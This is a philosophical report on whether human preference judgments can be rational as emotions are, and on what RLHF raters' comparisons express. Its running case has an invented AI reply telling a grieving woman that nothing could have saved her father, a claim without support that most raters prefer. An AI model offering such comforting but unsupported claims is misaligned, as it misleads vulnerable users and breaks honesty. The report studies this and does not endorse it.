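# Can human preference judgments be rational in the way emotions can be?

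## The question and the terms it needs

A preference judgment is a person's report that one option is preferable to another, such as an early train to a late one. Economists, psychologists and philosophers have long disagreed about what such reports mean and how to measure them. The disagreement now matters in practice because companies that build AI systems pay people to compare pairs of answers and then train the systems on the results. How much trust those results deserve depends in part on whether a preference judgment can be correct or mistaken, and if it can, about what.

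Comparing preferences with headaches, beliefs and fears helps clarify the question. A headache can have a cause, such as too little sleep, but it can't be mistaken, because it isn't about anything. A belief can be mistaken, as when someone thinks the last train leaves at eleven but it leaves at ten. Fear is more like belief than like a headache. A man who fears a harmless spider has got something wrong about the spider, even if the fear comes as quickly and involuntarily as a pain.

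One sign of the difference is that people can defend their emotions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Emotion* (2018) gives the example of an angry man who points to his antagonist's deprecatory tone. He is giving a reason for his anger, and nobody can defend a pain in the lower back that way. But in *Fittingness*, a volume introduced by Howard and Rowland, Oded Na'aman argues that even headaches and heart rates can suit their circumstances or fail to. If he is right, headaches are a poor contrast to emotions, but preferences would be even easier to assess. Howard and Rowland note that it is generally uncontroversial that emotions can get things right or wrong.

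Some preferences seem to be like headaches, which can't be mistaken. If one person likes tea better than coffee and another likes coffee better, it would be odd to say that either had made an error. Other preferences seem more like fear, which can be mistaken. Suppose a father prefers one child car seat over another because he thinks it is safer, but it is in fact the one that breaks in a crash. Most people would call that a mistake. A sceptic can reply that the mistake is all in his belief about the seat's safety, and that the preference is mistaken only because the belief is. Much therefore depends on whether a preference can still be mistaken when every belief behind it is true.

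Philosophers who think preference judgments can be rational in the same way as emotions often start from a fitting-attitude account of value, on which to be valuable is to be a fitting object of some favourable attitude. To be admirable is to merit admiration and, by natural extension, to be better is to merit preference. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* describes such accounts as a middle way between treating value as a basic fact with no further explanation and treating it as wholly a matter of how people do or would respond. On this account, a preference could be right or wrong about what is better, much as fear can be right or wrong about danger. It doesn't follow that everyone must prefer the same things. If either your friend or a stranger will die, and all else is equal, it seems fitting for you to prefer that your friend live, even if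 neither outcome is better from a neutral standpoint.

### Four ways to assess an attitude

People call attitudes "rational" or "irrational" on at least four different grounds, and an attitude can do well on one while failing on another.

An attitude is **fitting** when its object merits it. Anger at a colleague for insulting you behind your back is fitting only if he really did it, even if you heard convincing gossip that he had. Fit also depends on the attitude's strength, so anger can be the right response to an offence but far too strong. Likewise, a person may be right to prefer one option but prefer it by too much.

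An attitude is **warranted** when what the person has to go on supports it well. A walker who meets a very realistic rubber snake for the first time has a warranted fear, though nothing dangerous is there. *On the rationality of emotion regulation* (2021) describes the reverse case, in which a woman passes the same rubber snake every day and is afraid each time. One morning a real, dangerous snake is in its place, and she is afraid again. Her fear now fits, but only by accident, and she deserves no credit for it. Whether an attitude fits depends on how things are, not on what the person has to go on, so neither fit nor warrant guarantees the other.

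An attitude is **useful to have** when having it serves the person's interests. The Stanford entry on emotion describes a customer who has lost his receipt and shouts at a blameless clerk until the clerk gives in. His anger is neither fitting nor warranted, and it gets him what he wants. The reverse happens too. *On the rationality of emotion regulation* has a nurse whose disgust at a rotting wound is both fitting and warranted, and who may lose his job over reactions like it. (Whether an attitude is morally acceptable is a further matter again: a sexist joke may be funny, so that amusement fits it, and still be one that people ought not to laugh at.)

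A person's attitudes are **coherent** when they fit together. Someone who believes that flying is safe but dreads every flight is incoherent. If she believed instead that flying was dangerous, her attitudes would be coherent, though both the belief and the dread would be mistaken. Beliefs alone can also clash. In an example from Kiesewetter and Worsnip's *Structural Rationality*, a person believes that she is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that she has just overcooked the eggs. She has to give up at least one of these beliefs, but the clash by itself doesn't settle which is false.

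When people ask whether preferences can be rational in the way emotions can, they may have any of the four in mind. This report is mainly about fit and warrant. Usefulness is too weak a standard, because a bribe can make it useful to prefer the worse option without making that option any better. Coherence is also too weak, since a person could rank a thousand pairs of answers consistently and favour the worse answer every time. Terms vary in the literature. Franz Brentano wrote of "correct" attitudes and Allan Gibbard of "warranted" ones where many philosophers would now write "fitting". In this report, "correct" means "fitting", and "warranted" always concerns the person's evidence.

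### How raters' comparisons train an AI system

The usual procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, breaks it into four steps. The designers begin with a large language model, a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. It tends to reproduce the patterns in that text, including harmful ones. Raters then rank different replies from the model by some criterion, such as helpfulness or harmfulness. Where several people have ranked the same replies, the designers combine the rankings, for instance by majority. They use the combined rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which can score any reply, including those no rater has seen. Finally, they adjust the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. Some methods skip the reward model and train the language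 model directly on the comparisons, but they start from the same judgments.

Designers ask for comparisons because for many tasks nobody can write down the right answer. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert illustrates this with two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, which he got from two different AI models in February 2025. Asking which poem is better is unlike asking who is president of the United States. His heading for the example, "When Preference Replaces Correctness", describes the practice well, but it leaves open whether such tasks have no correct answer or have one that nobody can write down.

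Much engineering proceeds as if that didn't matter. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) lists three assumptions behind the dominant approach, drawn from an earlier critique by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues: that preferences adequately represent human values, that rationality consists in satisfying preferences as far as possible, and that fitting AI models to preference data is a sound way to make them safe. Someone who holds all three has no obvious use for the idea of a mistaken preference. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) rejects this view but still treats preference data as useful. It argues that people construct preferences from their values, norms and reasons, so preferences carry information about those things and can stand in for them, but should not themselves be an AI system's target. If that is right, people can also construct preferences badly, and the data will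 include those preferences.

### Two replies to a grieving daughter

This report uses one invented case throughout. A woman tells an AI model that her father has died of a heart attack and asks whether calling an ambulance sooner would have saved him. Ten raters see two replies.

- In **reply A** she would read that nothing could have changed the outcome. Nobody knows this.
- In **reply B** she would read, in kind words, that an earlier call might have saved him, with an explanation of why people so easily miss the signs.

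Seven of the ten raters prefer A.

This case is useful because it is less tidy than a pair of poems. The replies differ partly in tone and comfort, where it is natural to think that raters may simply disagree, and partly in a factual claim. Reply A may be true, since some heart attacks are fatal whatever anyone does, but it lacks support, because no one could be in a position to tell the woman so on the evidence in her message.

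Anthropic discusses a similar case in the constitution it wrote for its Claude models. Someone whose pet died of a preventable illness that wasn't caught in time asks whether they could have done something differently. Anthropic says Claude shouldn't necessarily state that nothing could have been done, but could point out that hindsight brings a clarity that wasn't available at the time, and that the grief reflects how much the owner cared. The aim is to avoid deceiving the owner while choosing with compassion what to emphasise. By that standard, reply A fails on its central claim, and reply B comes close to what Anthropic wants. But this is one company's policy for its own product, so it shows only that the seven raters disagree with Anthropic, not that they are wrong.

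### What a majority of seven could mean

The designers still have to decide what "seven out of ten" is a count of. They can interpret it in three ways.

On the **evidence reading**, the raters are something like witnesses. Seven people looked at both replies and judged A better, which is some reason to believe that A is better. The designers would be unreasonable to ignore that judgment, but they needn't accept it, because all seven could be wrong.

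On the **measurement reading**, the raters are respondents in a poll. The result is that people like them choose A over B about seven times in ten, which can be accurate even if A is the worse reply.

On the **entitlement reading**, the raters are more like voters. They are entitled to a say in how the system behaves, and the designers owe it to them to count their choices, even those the designers think unwise.

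The three readings follow Coyne's distinctions between raters who supply evidence about some fact, those who supply evidence about what a community believes or prefers, and those who have authority. Designers have reason to heed the first two kinds because of what they say, and the third because of who they are. Coyne also describes a role in which raters extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time for. For example, in their 2022 paper on InstructGPT, an early model of this kind, OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning it to their own preferences, and they screened prospective raters partly by how often they agreed with the researchers. Seven votes for A from raters in this role are a forecast of the designers' verdict. The designers can overrule it whenever they disagree, so the majority has no weight of its own.

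The right way to run the exercise depends on the reading. For evidence about whether reply A's claim holds up, a few emergency doctors would be more useful than a crowd. For a measurement, the designers want a sample that resembles the population, or people who are good at judging what that population thinks. For entitlement, Coyne argues, a representative or random group is needed, and probably also the designers' consent to accept its decisions, since the job alone gives a lone rater no authority over anyone. The reading also affects what it means that three raters chose B. If there is a fact to find, their dissent is a warning that somebody has missed it, and the designers might reasonably record only that A won. In a poll, the dissent is part of the finding, and recording "A" instead of "70 per cent A" loses information. In a vote, the three lost, but they were not necessarily mistaken.

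The ten raters may not all have been doing the same thing. InstructGPT's raters had instructions to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne observes that a rater with only these instructions can't tell whether to apply company policy, community standards or her own sense of the words. Some of the seven may have reported what they themselves would want to hear, and others what they thought most bereaved people would want.

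The readings can combine. Coyne borrows an analogy from the philosopher David Estlund, in which people have reason to accept a jury's verdict both because juries tend to find the truth and because the jurors were chosen at random. But only the evidence reading requires that preferences can be correct. If preferences, like headaches, can't be correct or incorrect, the seven votes can be a measurement or an exercise of a right, but not evidence that A is better.

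### The order of assessment

Someone deciding how much weight to give the ten ratings can do so in steps. The order matters, because there is no point in asking whether a rater's preference was mistaken if she clicked at random.

1. Take the standard from emotions: work out what makes fear or anger fitting and warranted, and what of that could apply to a preference.
2. Find the state of mind behind each rating. A click on A may express a belief that A is better, a liking for A, a guess at what the employer wants, or no opinion at all.
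3. Test whether the ratings are more than noise, for example by asking whether the same raters would choose A again next week, or with the replies in the opposite order.
4. Set a standard of correctness: say what would have to be true of the two replies for a preference for A to fit. The obvious candidate is that A is better, which calls for some account of better in what respect, and for whom.
5. Check the beliefs and reasons behind the preference. A rater who chose A in the belief that such heart attacks are always fatal is in a different position from one who saw that the claim had no support and valued the comfort more.
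6. Separate mistakes from permissible disagreement, since two raters may weigh comfort against candour differently without either being in error.
7. Find where the comparison with belief gives out, and which demands on a rational believer have no counterpart for someone who merely prefers.
8. Decide how much weight the ratings should carry when an AI system learns from them.

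## How an emotion is judged rational or irrational

People who call an emotion irrational may mean that it doesn't match the world or that it doesn't benefit the person who has it. Ronald de Sousa distinguished these complaints in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987). An emotion is cognitively rational to the extent that it represents the world as it is and is supported by the person's evidence. It is strategically rational to the extent that it leads the person to act in their own interests. Fit, warrant and coherence are standards of cognitive rationality, while usefulness is a standard of strategic rationality.

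The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in an entry de Sousa co-wrote, gives an example of strategic failure in which a man in a burning house panics, ignores the fireman and runs for the nearest door, which leads to the only part of the house without an exit. He was right to want to get out, but panic made him choose a hopeless way of doing it. A job applicant who loses his temper with the interviewer has a different problem, since picking a fight is against his interests however well he does it. Neither failure affects whether the emotion fits the situation. The man's fear is fitting because the house is on fire, even though the fear leads to his death.

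To assess whether an emotion fits, we need to know what it is supposed to match. De Sousa's answer builds on a distinction from Anthony Kenny's *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963). The particular object of a fear is whatever the person is afraid of, such as a dog or a diagnosis. Its formal object is danger, the property she implicitly ascribes to that thing by being afraid of it. On the usual list, the formal object of anger is a slight, that of sadness a loss, and that of shame a failure to live up to one's ideal of oneself. An emotion fits when its particular object has the property ascribed to it. For example, a deprecatory tone can justify anger because it is a slight.

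The list is controversial because it commits its defenders to the claim that each type of emotion, by its nature, ascribes one specific property. Moods also pose a difficulty. Someone may be depressed about nothing in particular, and if her mood has neither kind of object, it's hard to see how it could be mistaken. (Some philosophers reply that a mood takes the whole world as its object.) A preference has two particular objects, but it isn't obvious whether a person who prefers one to the other thereby ascribes any property to them.

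### Shape, size and the cruel joke

Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson, in *The Moralistic Fallacy* (2000), distinguish two ways in which an emotion can fail to fit. It has the wrong shape if its object lacks the relevant property, as when someone is ashamed of an accent that isn't shameful. It has the wrong size if the object has the property but the emotion is too strong or too weak for it. Mason's examples in *Dimensions of Emotional Fit* are Josephine, who is only slightly ashamed of something very shameful, and Mike, who strongly admires someone who is only a little admirable. There may often be a range of proportionate strengths rather than one exact amount.

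As with the sexist joke, whether the emotion is morally good to feel is a separate question. A guest may be wrong to laugh at a cruel and accurate impression of an absent friend's stammer. Someone who infers from this that the impression isn't funny commits what D'Arms and Jacobson call the moralistic fallacy. They make the same point about a widowed mother who ought to hold back her grief for her children's sake. Her duty to the children doesn't make her husband's death any less of a loss. Such considerations are wrong-kind reasons because they count for or against having the emotion without bearing on whether its object merits it.

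Moral facts can still be relevant to fit when they are facts about the object. Mason notes that a person may be admirable partly because of her moral character. Similarly, reply A would mislead the grieving daughter, and this can count against preferring it because it is a fact about the reply. A rater would look cold if he chose reply B, but that is a fact about his choosing and has no bearing on which reply is better.

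Most philosophers of emotion now accept that fit and moral assessment are separate. Yao (2023), in *The good fit*, argues that they are not always separate. She agrees that an emotion can't be inaccurate because it is wrong to feel, just as a belief can't be false because it is wicked. She also accepts the verdicts on grief and jokes, as long as the moral objection comes from a rule or a calculation of harms. But she defends an older idea, associated with Aristotle, that a virtuous person is properly attuned to everything that matters. On this view, people can't come to feel the right way about things without caring about the right things. Feeling accurately is therefore a moral as well as an intellectual achievement, and calling an emotion fitting endorses it on both counts.

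One of Yao's examples comes from Gabrielle Taylor, who discusses the thought that anger may always be wrong because "it is wrong to be so concerned with what is due to one". D'Arms and Jacobson read this as a moral objection to feeling angry, and think Taylor misuses it as proof that anger never fits. Yao finds that reading strained. The thought could also be that what angry people are owed matters less than it seems to them in their anger, which would be a claim about accuracy.

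D'Arms and Jacobson offer a counterexample to the Aristotelian idea. A brave soldier faces a battle that must not be lost. Fear would only get in the way, so the ideally courageous soldier feels none, yet fear would be fitting because the battle is dangerous. The virtuous response therefore seems to differ from the fitting one. But the counterexample works only if ideal courage excludes fear, and an Aristotelian can deny that, since a soldier might be as afraid as the danger warrants and still hold his position.

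This dispute makes only a limited difference for preferences. Yao and her opponents agree that the good or bad effects of having an attitude don't make it fitting, so on either view a bribe or threat can't make a preference fitting. But Yao's view would affect the choice of judges. If it takes good character to see what is funny or frightening, it may also take good character to see which of two replies is better.

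### Three accounts of what fit is

In *Emotions, Values, and Agency* (2016), Christine Tappolet treats emotions as something like perceptions of value. In a passage quoted in Naar's *The Fittingness of Emotions*, she compares fear of a harmless little spider with seeing poppies as blue. The fear represents the spider as fearsome when it isn't, just as the visual experience represents the poppies as blue when they aren't. On this account, an emotion is fitting if it is accurate. The account is appealing partly because accuracy is much better understood than fit, and partly because emotions could then serve as basic evidence. Someone who sees a red stain on the wall needs no further argument to believe that it's there, and perhaps someone who fears something needs no further argument to believe that it's a threat.

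Deonna and Teroni (2022), in *Emotions and Their Correctness Conditions*, agree that fear of a dog is correct only if the dog is threatening, but they deny that fear represents the threat. They draw on a comparison with belief. If you believe there is beer in the fridge and there isn't, you are mistaken. You aren't mistaken if you merely imagine there is beer, even if you imagine that it is *true* that there is. So a belief gets its standard of correctness from what believing involves rather than from extra content. You rely on the proposition in your reasoning, assent to it when it comes up, and respond to evidence for and against it. They argue that fear likewise gets its standard from how a frightened person engages with the dog. Her attention fixes on it and she prepares to get away. Anger is a sustained hostility towards an offender, disgust an effort to avoid contact, and admiration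 a kind of absorbed exploration.

A critic can object that hostility is only a psychological fact about somebody, which may be strong or weak but which we have no reason to call correct or incorrect. Deonna and Teroni reply that anger responds to evidence that someone has given offence, as belief responds to evidence of truth. If people were hostile regardless of such evidence, there would be no standard for judging their hostility. Deonna and Teroni acknowledge that their account therefore depends on empirical psychology. If research showed that people in some cultures became hostile only for strategic advantage, people in others on moral grounds, and very few people because of anything like an offence, then offence couldn't be the formal object of their hostility. Deonna and Teroni think the actual findings support their account.

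If emotions react to evidence of value, as this account says, a person must have some grasp of the value before the emotion begins, so emotions can't be basic evidence in the way Tappolet hopes. Deonna and Teroni consider what that grasp could be. People often apply a concept first ("that was an insult"), but infants and some animals seem to have emotions without such concepts. Perhaps all offences share a recognisable look, though this seems doubtful. Or perhaps a person only needs to notice ordinary facts that amount to an offence in the circumstances, such as that a man stepped on their foot on purpose. It is unclear whether anger at such facts is a reaction to the offence as such, but it may be if the person would get angry when there is an offence and not otherwise.

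Deonna and Teroni's discussion of desire matters most for preferences. On the standard view, the world can satisfy or frustrate a desire, but a desire can't be correct or incorrect. Your desire to walk in the forest just draws you towards the forest. Philosophers often challenge this view with Warren Quinn's example of a man who can't help switching on every radio near him. He sees nothing good in it, and many would say that he has an urge, not a genuine desire. If genuine desires respond to whether a thing is good and how it compares with other aims, they may have a standard of correctness. Deonna and Teroni don't commit themselves to this conclusion, but they show what would have to be true for it to hold. Weighing a thing against other aims is close to what people do when they prefer one option to another, so it makes sense to ask whether preferences also shift with evidence about which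 option is better.

Naar thinks it is a mistake to model fit on truth at all, and offers four arguments.

- People say that someone's deeds merit admiration, meaning that the deeds speak in favour of admiring her. The truth of a proposition doesn't by itself speak in favour of believing it. Evidence does that.
- Someone who wants a saucer of mud has misjudged its value, but he could have misjudged it without wanting it. The wanting seems to be a mistake on top of the misjudgment.
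- If you admire an impostor on excellent evidence, people may say that your admiration was appropriate from your perspective. Nobody says that a false belief was true from your perspective. "Appropriate" behaves more like "justified" than like "true".
- Retaliating can be an appropriate response to an insult, and so can being angry. The insult seems to make both appropriate in the same way, but retaliation doesn't represent anything.

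Naar concludes that fit is a normative relation: when an emotion fits, something about the object supports feeling it.

The argument about the impostor loses much of its force once we distinguish fit from warrant, because a defender of accuracy can say that the admiration is warranted but doesn't fit, and that the everyday word "appropriate" covers both. The saucer of mud is harder to explain away, and because it concerns desire, it applies easily to preferences. But it doesn't answer the sceptic who says that a father who prefers the wrong car seat is mistaken only in his beliefs. The man who wants the mud has also misjudged its value, so the example can't show that an attitude may be mistaken when every judgment behind it is correct.

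The three accounts differ on what preferences must be like to be judged as emotions are. On Tappolet's account, preferring A to B would have to represent A as better. On Deonna and Teroni's account, it would be enough for preferring to be the kind of attitude that responds to evidence that one option is better. Naar's account requires the least, since it allows that even actions can fit, so someone who doubts that preferences represent anything could still hold that they fit or fail to fit.

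### Why the urge to act must fit as well

Mason argues that fit can't just be accurate representation, because that leaves out too much of what people criticise when they call an emotion excessive. Suppose Tony's fear accurately represents something as mildly dangerous, but he can't attend to anything else and is desperate to get away. His fear as a whole is too strong. Or suppose Sophie commits a minor faux pas, keeps thinking about it and says she can never show her face again. A friend who tells her it wasn't that embarrassing is partly criticising her brooding and her wish to hide.

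Emotions motivate people in an unusual way that psychologists call control precedence. When a woman absorbed in a book sees a large dog bounding towards her, for example, fear interrupts her reading, prepares her body to run, and keeps her attention on the dog until she is safe. These effects can be out of proportion to the danger. An emotion can also fail to fit because it represents its object inaccurately, even when its motivation is proportionate. Peter's urge to make amends for betraying Sonia matches what he did, but his guilt represents the betrayal as less serious than it was. Mason therefore proposes that an emotion fits when it represents its object accurately and when, on balance, reasons of the right kind support its motivation.

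D'Arms has suggested that the simpler view can be saved if attention and motivation are part of how an emotion represents its object. Tony's desperation would then mean that his fear does represent the thing as very dangerous. Mason replies that ten years after a minor wrong, a victim who still resents it may see its seriousness as clearly as ever and yet hardly be moved by it. That seems right, but it raises a difficulty for Mason too. The two-part test appears to count her accurate but weak resentment as too weak, unless her reasons for being moved have also faded.

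Some emotions don't move people to act. Nobody who resents how Severus Snape treats Harry Potter sets out to hold him to account. Mason argues that a missing motivation is a defect only in some cases. Guilt over a real wrong that you could still put right is defective if it doesn't move you to act, but indignation at a fictional character isn't, and is judged only on its accuracy. A rater is often more like the reader of a novel than like someone with a real wrong to put right, because she compares two replies to a stranger's question and will never act on either. Her preference therefore needn't be at fault if it involves no urge to act.

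### Fear of flying, and other conflicts with judgment

Emotions usually follow beliefs. If you are angry at a colleague over an insult, your anger will probably go away once you learn he never made it. Philosophers call an emotion recalcitrant when it persists against the person's own judgment. The standard example is someone who dreads every flight but believes flying is safe.

This case is a problem for the old Stoic view that emotions are judgments. On that view, the nervous flyer judges both that flying is dangerous and that it isn't, which seems a much cruder confusion than the one she is in. Tappolet's comparison of emotion with perception explains how the conflict is possible without contradictory beliefs. Flying may feel dangerous to someone who knows that it's safe, just as a stick half in water looks bent to people who know that it's straight. But the comparison doesn't explain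 why the fear seems irrational, since nobody is irrational because a stick looks bent to them. Silva (2022) points out in *Emotions and their Reasons* that people ask for and give reasons for their emotions, which they don't normally do for their perceptions.

Deonna and Teroni's account makes it easier to say what has gone wrong. If fear, like belief, ought to respond to evidence, then the flyer's fear is at fault for not responding to evidence she has. Their idea that people can react directly to ordinary facts also helps explain how this happens. She reacts to the height and the shaking, which in other situations might well amount to danger. But they can't allow too many such cases, because if fear generally failed to respond to evidence, it would lose the sensitivity its standard depends on. On Naar's account, the flyer makes only the second of the two errors in the mud example. She judges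 the danger correctly but has a feeling that nothing supports.

When an emotion conflicts with a person's beliefs, the beliefs may be at fault, though most discussions assume that the emotion is. Silva discusses what Alison Jaggar called outlaw emotions, which clash with a whole system of beliefs and not just with one. For example, a woman sincerely believes in the value of being a housewife and takes pride in it, but is sometimes angry about her confinement to the home. Her anger may make her aware of something that her beliefs have kept her from noticing. Similarly, Huckleberry Finn judges that he ought to turn in his friend Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but his love and respect for Jim stop him and are a better guide than his judgment.

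Such cases also bear on what makes an emotion responsive to reasons. Tappolet, Karen Jones and Peter Goldie hold, roughly, that a person's emotions are responsive if she has habits of reflection that would lead her to distrust an emotion when she had reason to. Silva objects that the housewife seems to have reason to distrust her anger, since it conflicts with so much else that she believes, and that good habits of reflection might well suppress it. Silva prefers to say that a fact can be a reason for an emotion directly, whatever the person's reflective habits. On that view, the housewife's confinement is a reason for her to be angry even while she thinks it isn't. A rater who dislikes a reply that satisfies all her instructions may be in the same position, since the conflict shows that something is wrong but the mistake could be in the instructions.

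### Whether there are reasons for emotions at all

In *There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes* (2018), Barry Maguire accepts that emotions can fit or fail to fit, but he denies that the facts that make them fit are reasons. In his view, reasons have weights, combine and compete. When you decide whether to take a job, the salary counts in favour, the commute counts against, and a second drawback may tip the balance. Maguire argues that the facts that make emotions fit don't work like this. If a friend gets a job that you wanted too, it is fitting to be glad about her success and sad about your loss, and the loss doesn't make the gladness any less fitting.

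Silva agrees with him about that much. She explains it by saying that formal objects are narrow: sadness concerns loss and gladness concerns something else, so facts that support one have no bearing on the other. But she thinks facts that bear on a single emotion can combine or compete, and she suspects that Maguire's idea of a reason is so narrow that it would rule out reasons for beliefs as well. She holds that reasons for emotions are a third kind, distinct from reasons for belief, which concern truth, and reasons for action, which concern the good of acting. A reason for an emotion concerns a property such as danger or offence, and responding to it requires feeling something, not merely judging that the feeling is merited.

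Mason describes a case in which facts do compete over one emotion. Someone breaks an important promise to bring about a small amount of good. The broken promise counts in favour of guilt and the good counts against it. If the promise weighs more, guilt fits, and how much more it weighs determines how guilty the person should feel. The case seems to have everything Maguire says is missing. Faraci also rejects Maguire's argument in a reply, *We Have No Reason to Think There Are No Reasons for Affective Attitudes* (2020), which Naar considers forceful. Naar adds that even if Maguire were right, fit would still be a normative matter, because Maguire himself treats it as one.

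Maguire's best evidence is the mixed feelings about a friend's new job, but preferences don't work that way. Someone comparing the two replies to the grieving daughter has to weigh A's comfort against its unsupported claim, and a second unsupported claim would count further against A. So preferences could have reasons in Maguire's demanding sense even if fear and gladness don't. In this respect, though, preferences are more like decisions than emotions, so the comparison with emotions may not hold completely.

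### What a preference would need to have

If preferences can be rational in the way emotions can, they should share six features with them.

1. There is a formal object, some property that the attitude has to match, as fear has to match danger. For preferences the obvious candidate is being better.
2. The attitude responds to grounds. A rater who would go on choosing reply A whatever she learned about heart attacks is too much like the man with the radios.
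3. It can be out of proportion. Many rating forms ask how much better one reply is, and a rater could get the order right and the amount wrong.
4. Fit and warrant can come apart, so that a person may prefer the worse option on excellent evidence, or the better one by luck.
5. Fit and usefulness can come apart, as they would if someone bribed the raters to prefer A.
6. The attitude can conflict with the person's own judgment. Someone might sincerely judge that B is better and find that she still prefers A, and it would take further inquiry to discover whether the preference or the judgment was at fault.

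## Identifying the state of mind behind a rating

Suppose Maya is one of the seven raters who chose reply A, which tells the grieving woman that nothing could have saved her father. The designers' only evidence of Maya's state of mind is her click. Whether that click can be mistaken depends on what it expresses, just as a shout can be mistaken if it expresses fear but not if it expresses pain. Economists and philosophers have offered at least five accounts of what a preference is, and her click would express something different under each.

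### A disposition to choose

Economists once explained choices by the pleasure people expected from them, which nobody could measure accurately. In 1938 Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference by choice instead, to drop "the last vestiges of the utility analysis" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences*, 2006). On this approach, called revealed preference, someone who takes an apple when she could have had a pear prefers the apple, whatever went on in her mind. Most economists haven't followed Samuelson that far, and he may have changed his mind later, but some still hold that preferences merely describe patterns of choice.

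On this account, Maya's preference for A is just her tendency to choose it. The tendency can be consistent or inconsistent, but it can't be correct or incorrect, because the account leaves out any view of the replies that could be right or wrong. If her tendency responded to evidence about which reply was better, it might have a standard of correctness, as Deonna and Teroni argue hostility does. But that would bring back the psychology Samuelson wanted to remove.

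In *Rational Fools*, the economist Amartya Sen (1977) objects to inferring preferences from choices alone, because choices aren't the only source of information about what people prefer. He also argues that a choice may be a compromise among many considerations, and the person's own welfare may be only one of them. If preference and utility are defined by choice, a consistent person maximises her own utility whether she is an egoist, an altruist or a class-conscious militant. Sen grants that this theory of revealed preference isn't empty, since it requires people to choose consistently and they might not. But he objects that it is circular, because it explains behaviour by preferences that it defines by behaviour.

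What Sen calls commitment can affect a choice. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) discusses his contrast between commitment and sympathy. If knowing that someone is being tortured makes you ill, and you try to stop it, you act from sympathy. If you feel no worse but try to stop it because you think it is wrong, you act from commitment. An observer might see no difference. Similarly, Maya may have thought B was the better reply but clicked on A because she had agreed to follow the instructions, which she thought put kindness first.

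Choices also depend on beliefs. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Subjective total comparative evaluations* (2023), borrows an example from Francesco Guala. Vincent eats at Pizza Bella Napoli because he prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but eats at Bella Napoli because he wrongly believes Vesuvio is closed. Johanna Thoma, who defends a version of revealed preference, replies that economists can describe Tony as choosing only among the restaurants he believes are open. Hausman answers that Tony and Vincent would then be making different choices that nobody could tell apart by watching where they eat. The same problem could affect Maya's rating. If the end of reply B was off her screen, she may have rejected it because she thought it was unfinished.

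Another difficulty with ratings is that Maya doesn't really choose between the replies. Hausman points out that people have preferences about who wins an election, though each voter chooses only how to vote. Similarly, Maya chooses only which button to press, and her click doesn't determine what the woman reads. Strictly speaking, it reveals a preference for pressing that button, perhaps because A was on the left and she wanted to finish quickly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that we can treat people's answers about their preferences as further behaviour or as reports on their own minds. The designers can treat Maya's answer as behaviour if they only want to predict clicks, but to treat it as a report, they need to know what she is reporting.

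### A stronger liking for one reply

A rater may be reporting that she likes one reply more than the other. Mulligan, in *Is preference primitive?*, considers what such a preference would be. If Sam is very pleased about one thing and slightly pleased about another, it's natural to say he prefers the first. But his preference is only a relation between the two degrees of pleasure, not a third attitude with its own object. Similarly, Mulligan says, someone who believes two things separately doesn't thereby have a third belief in both together. Sam may have no impression that either thing is better, and he may even lack the concept of one thing being better than another.

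A preference of this kind can't be correct or mistaken in itself. The likings can be, since on the view Mulligan describes, it is correct to be pleased by something pleasant. If Maya likes A far more than it merits, her preference is mistaken only because her liking is. The sceptic makes a similar claim about the father and the car seat, but places the error in a belief. To find Maya's error, the designers would have to ask how much she liked each reply, because a comparison doesn't show this.

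The account works best when the attitudes are of one kind. Mulligan imagines someone who admires one person enormously and adores another a little, and he finds it far from obvious that these facts determine a preference. Maya would be in a similar position if A moved her and B earned her respect, but she would still have to click on one of them.

Some comparisons in training data are derived from separate scores. In *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert distinguishes ratings, which score a single reply, from rankings, which compare replies. UltraFeedback, a dataset for training language models, pairs highly rated replies with low-rated ones, so each pair can serve as a comparison even if nobody compared the two replies.

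Maya's liking for A would matter more if likings carried information about value. Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, proposes that they do. He argues that economists' concept of preference can't define human values because it ignores what happens inside the person. For example, in one game, three-year-olds get the treats from whichever tray they *don't* point at. Many point at the tray with more treats even though they understand the rule, and it would be odd to conclude that they prefer fewer treats.

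Sotala starts instead from reinforcement learning, the theory of how an agent learns from rewards. In that theory, a situation's value is the reward the agent can expect from then on. He suggests that people form concepts that group situations in which they have found rewards, and that the brain records the value of these concepts at least partly through affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feelings that come with them. Some evidence fits this. In one study, high school students' feelings about images of health-related behaviours predicted how much they engaged in those behaviours. Rats usually dislike very salty tastes but begin to like them when short of salt, as we'd expect if liking tracks what an animal currently needs. But wanting and liking involve different processes in the brain, and either can occur without the other. Sotala focuses on liking because it seems closer to what people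 really value, and he calls this a preliminary conjecture.

If he is right, likings have a standard of a sort, since a feeling can be a poor guide to future reward. But the designers need a different standard. Maya's warm feeling about reply A may accurately reflect how much such words have comforted her in the past, but it would still be no evidence that doctors could have done nothing for the woman's father.

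### Being struck by one thing as better

Sometimes one thing just strikes us as better than another. In Mulligan's example, Giorgio quickly looks over two handbags and picks one. Mulligan calls such an episode a "preferring", a translation of Brentano's term *Vorziehen*. It happens at a particular moment and may begin a lasting preference, much as an act of judging typically begins a belief.

Mulligan doubts that Giorgio must be judging one bag to be better. Many philosophers deny that seeing something is the same as judging that it is there, and similar arguments suggest that a thing can seem better to us without our judging that it is. Mulligan thinks preferring is affective, because "one's heart turns in one direction rather than another", but he denies that it is an emotion, for two reasons.

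- **It has no valence.** Admiration is for its object and contempt is against it, but preferring is neither for nor against anything. A patient who prefers the less painful of two operations needn't feel favourably about either. Mulligan compares preferring with surprise in this respect.
- **It has no polar opposite.** Belief is opposed to disbelief, but an act of judging has no opposite, and Mulligan thinks preferring is like judging. It may seem that preferring B to A is the opposite of preferring A to B. He could reply that this is the same kind of response with its objects swapped, whereas contempt is a different response from admiration.

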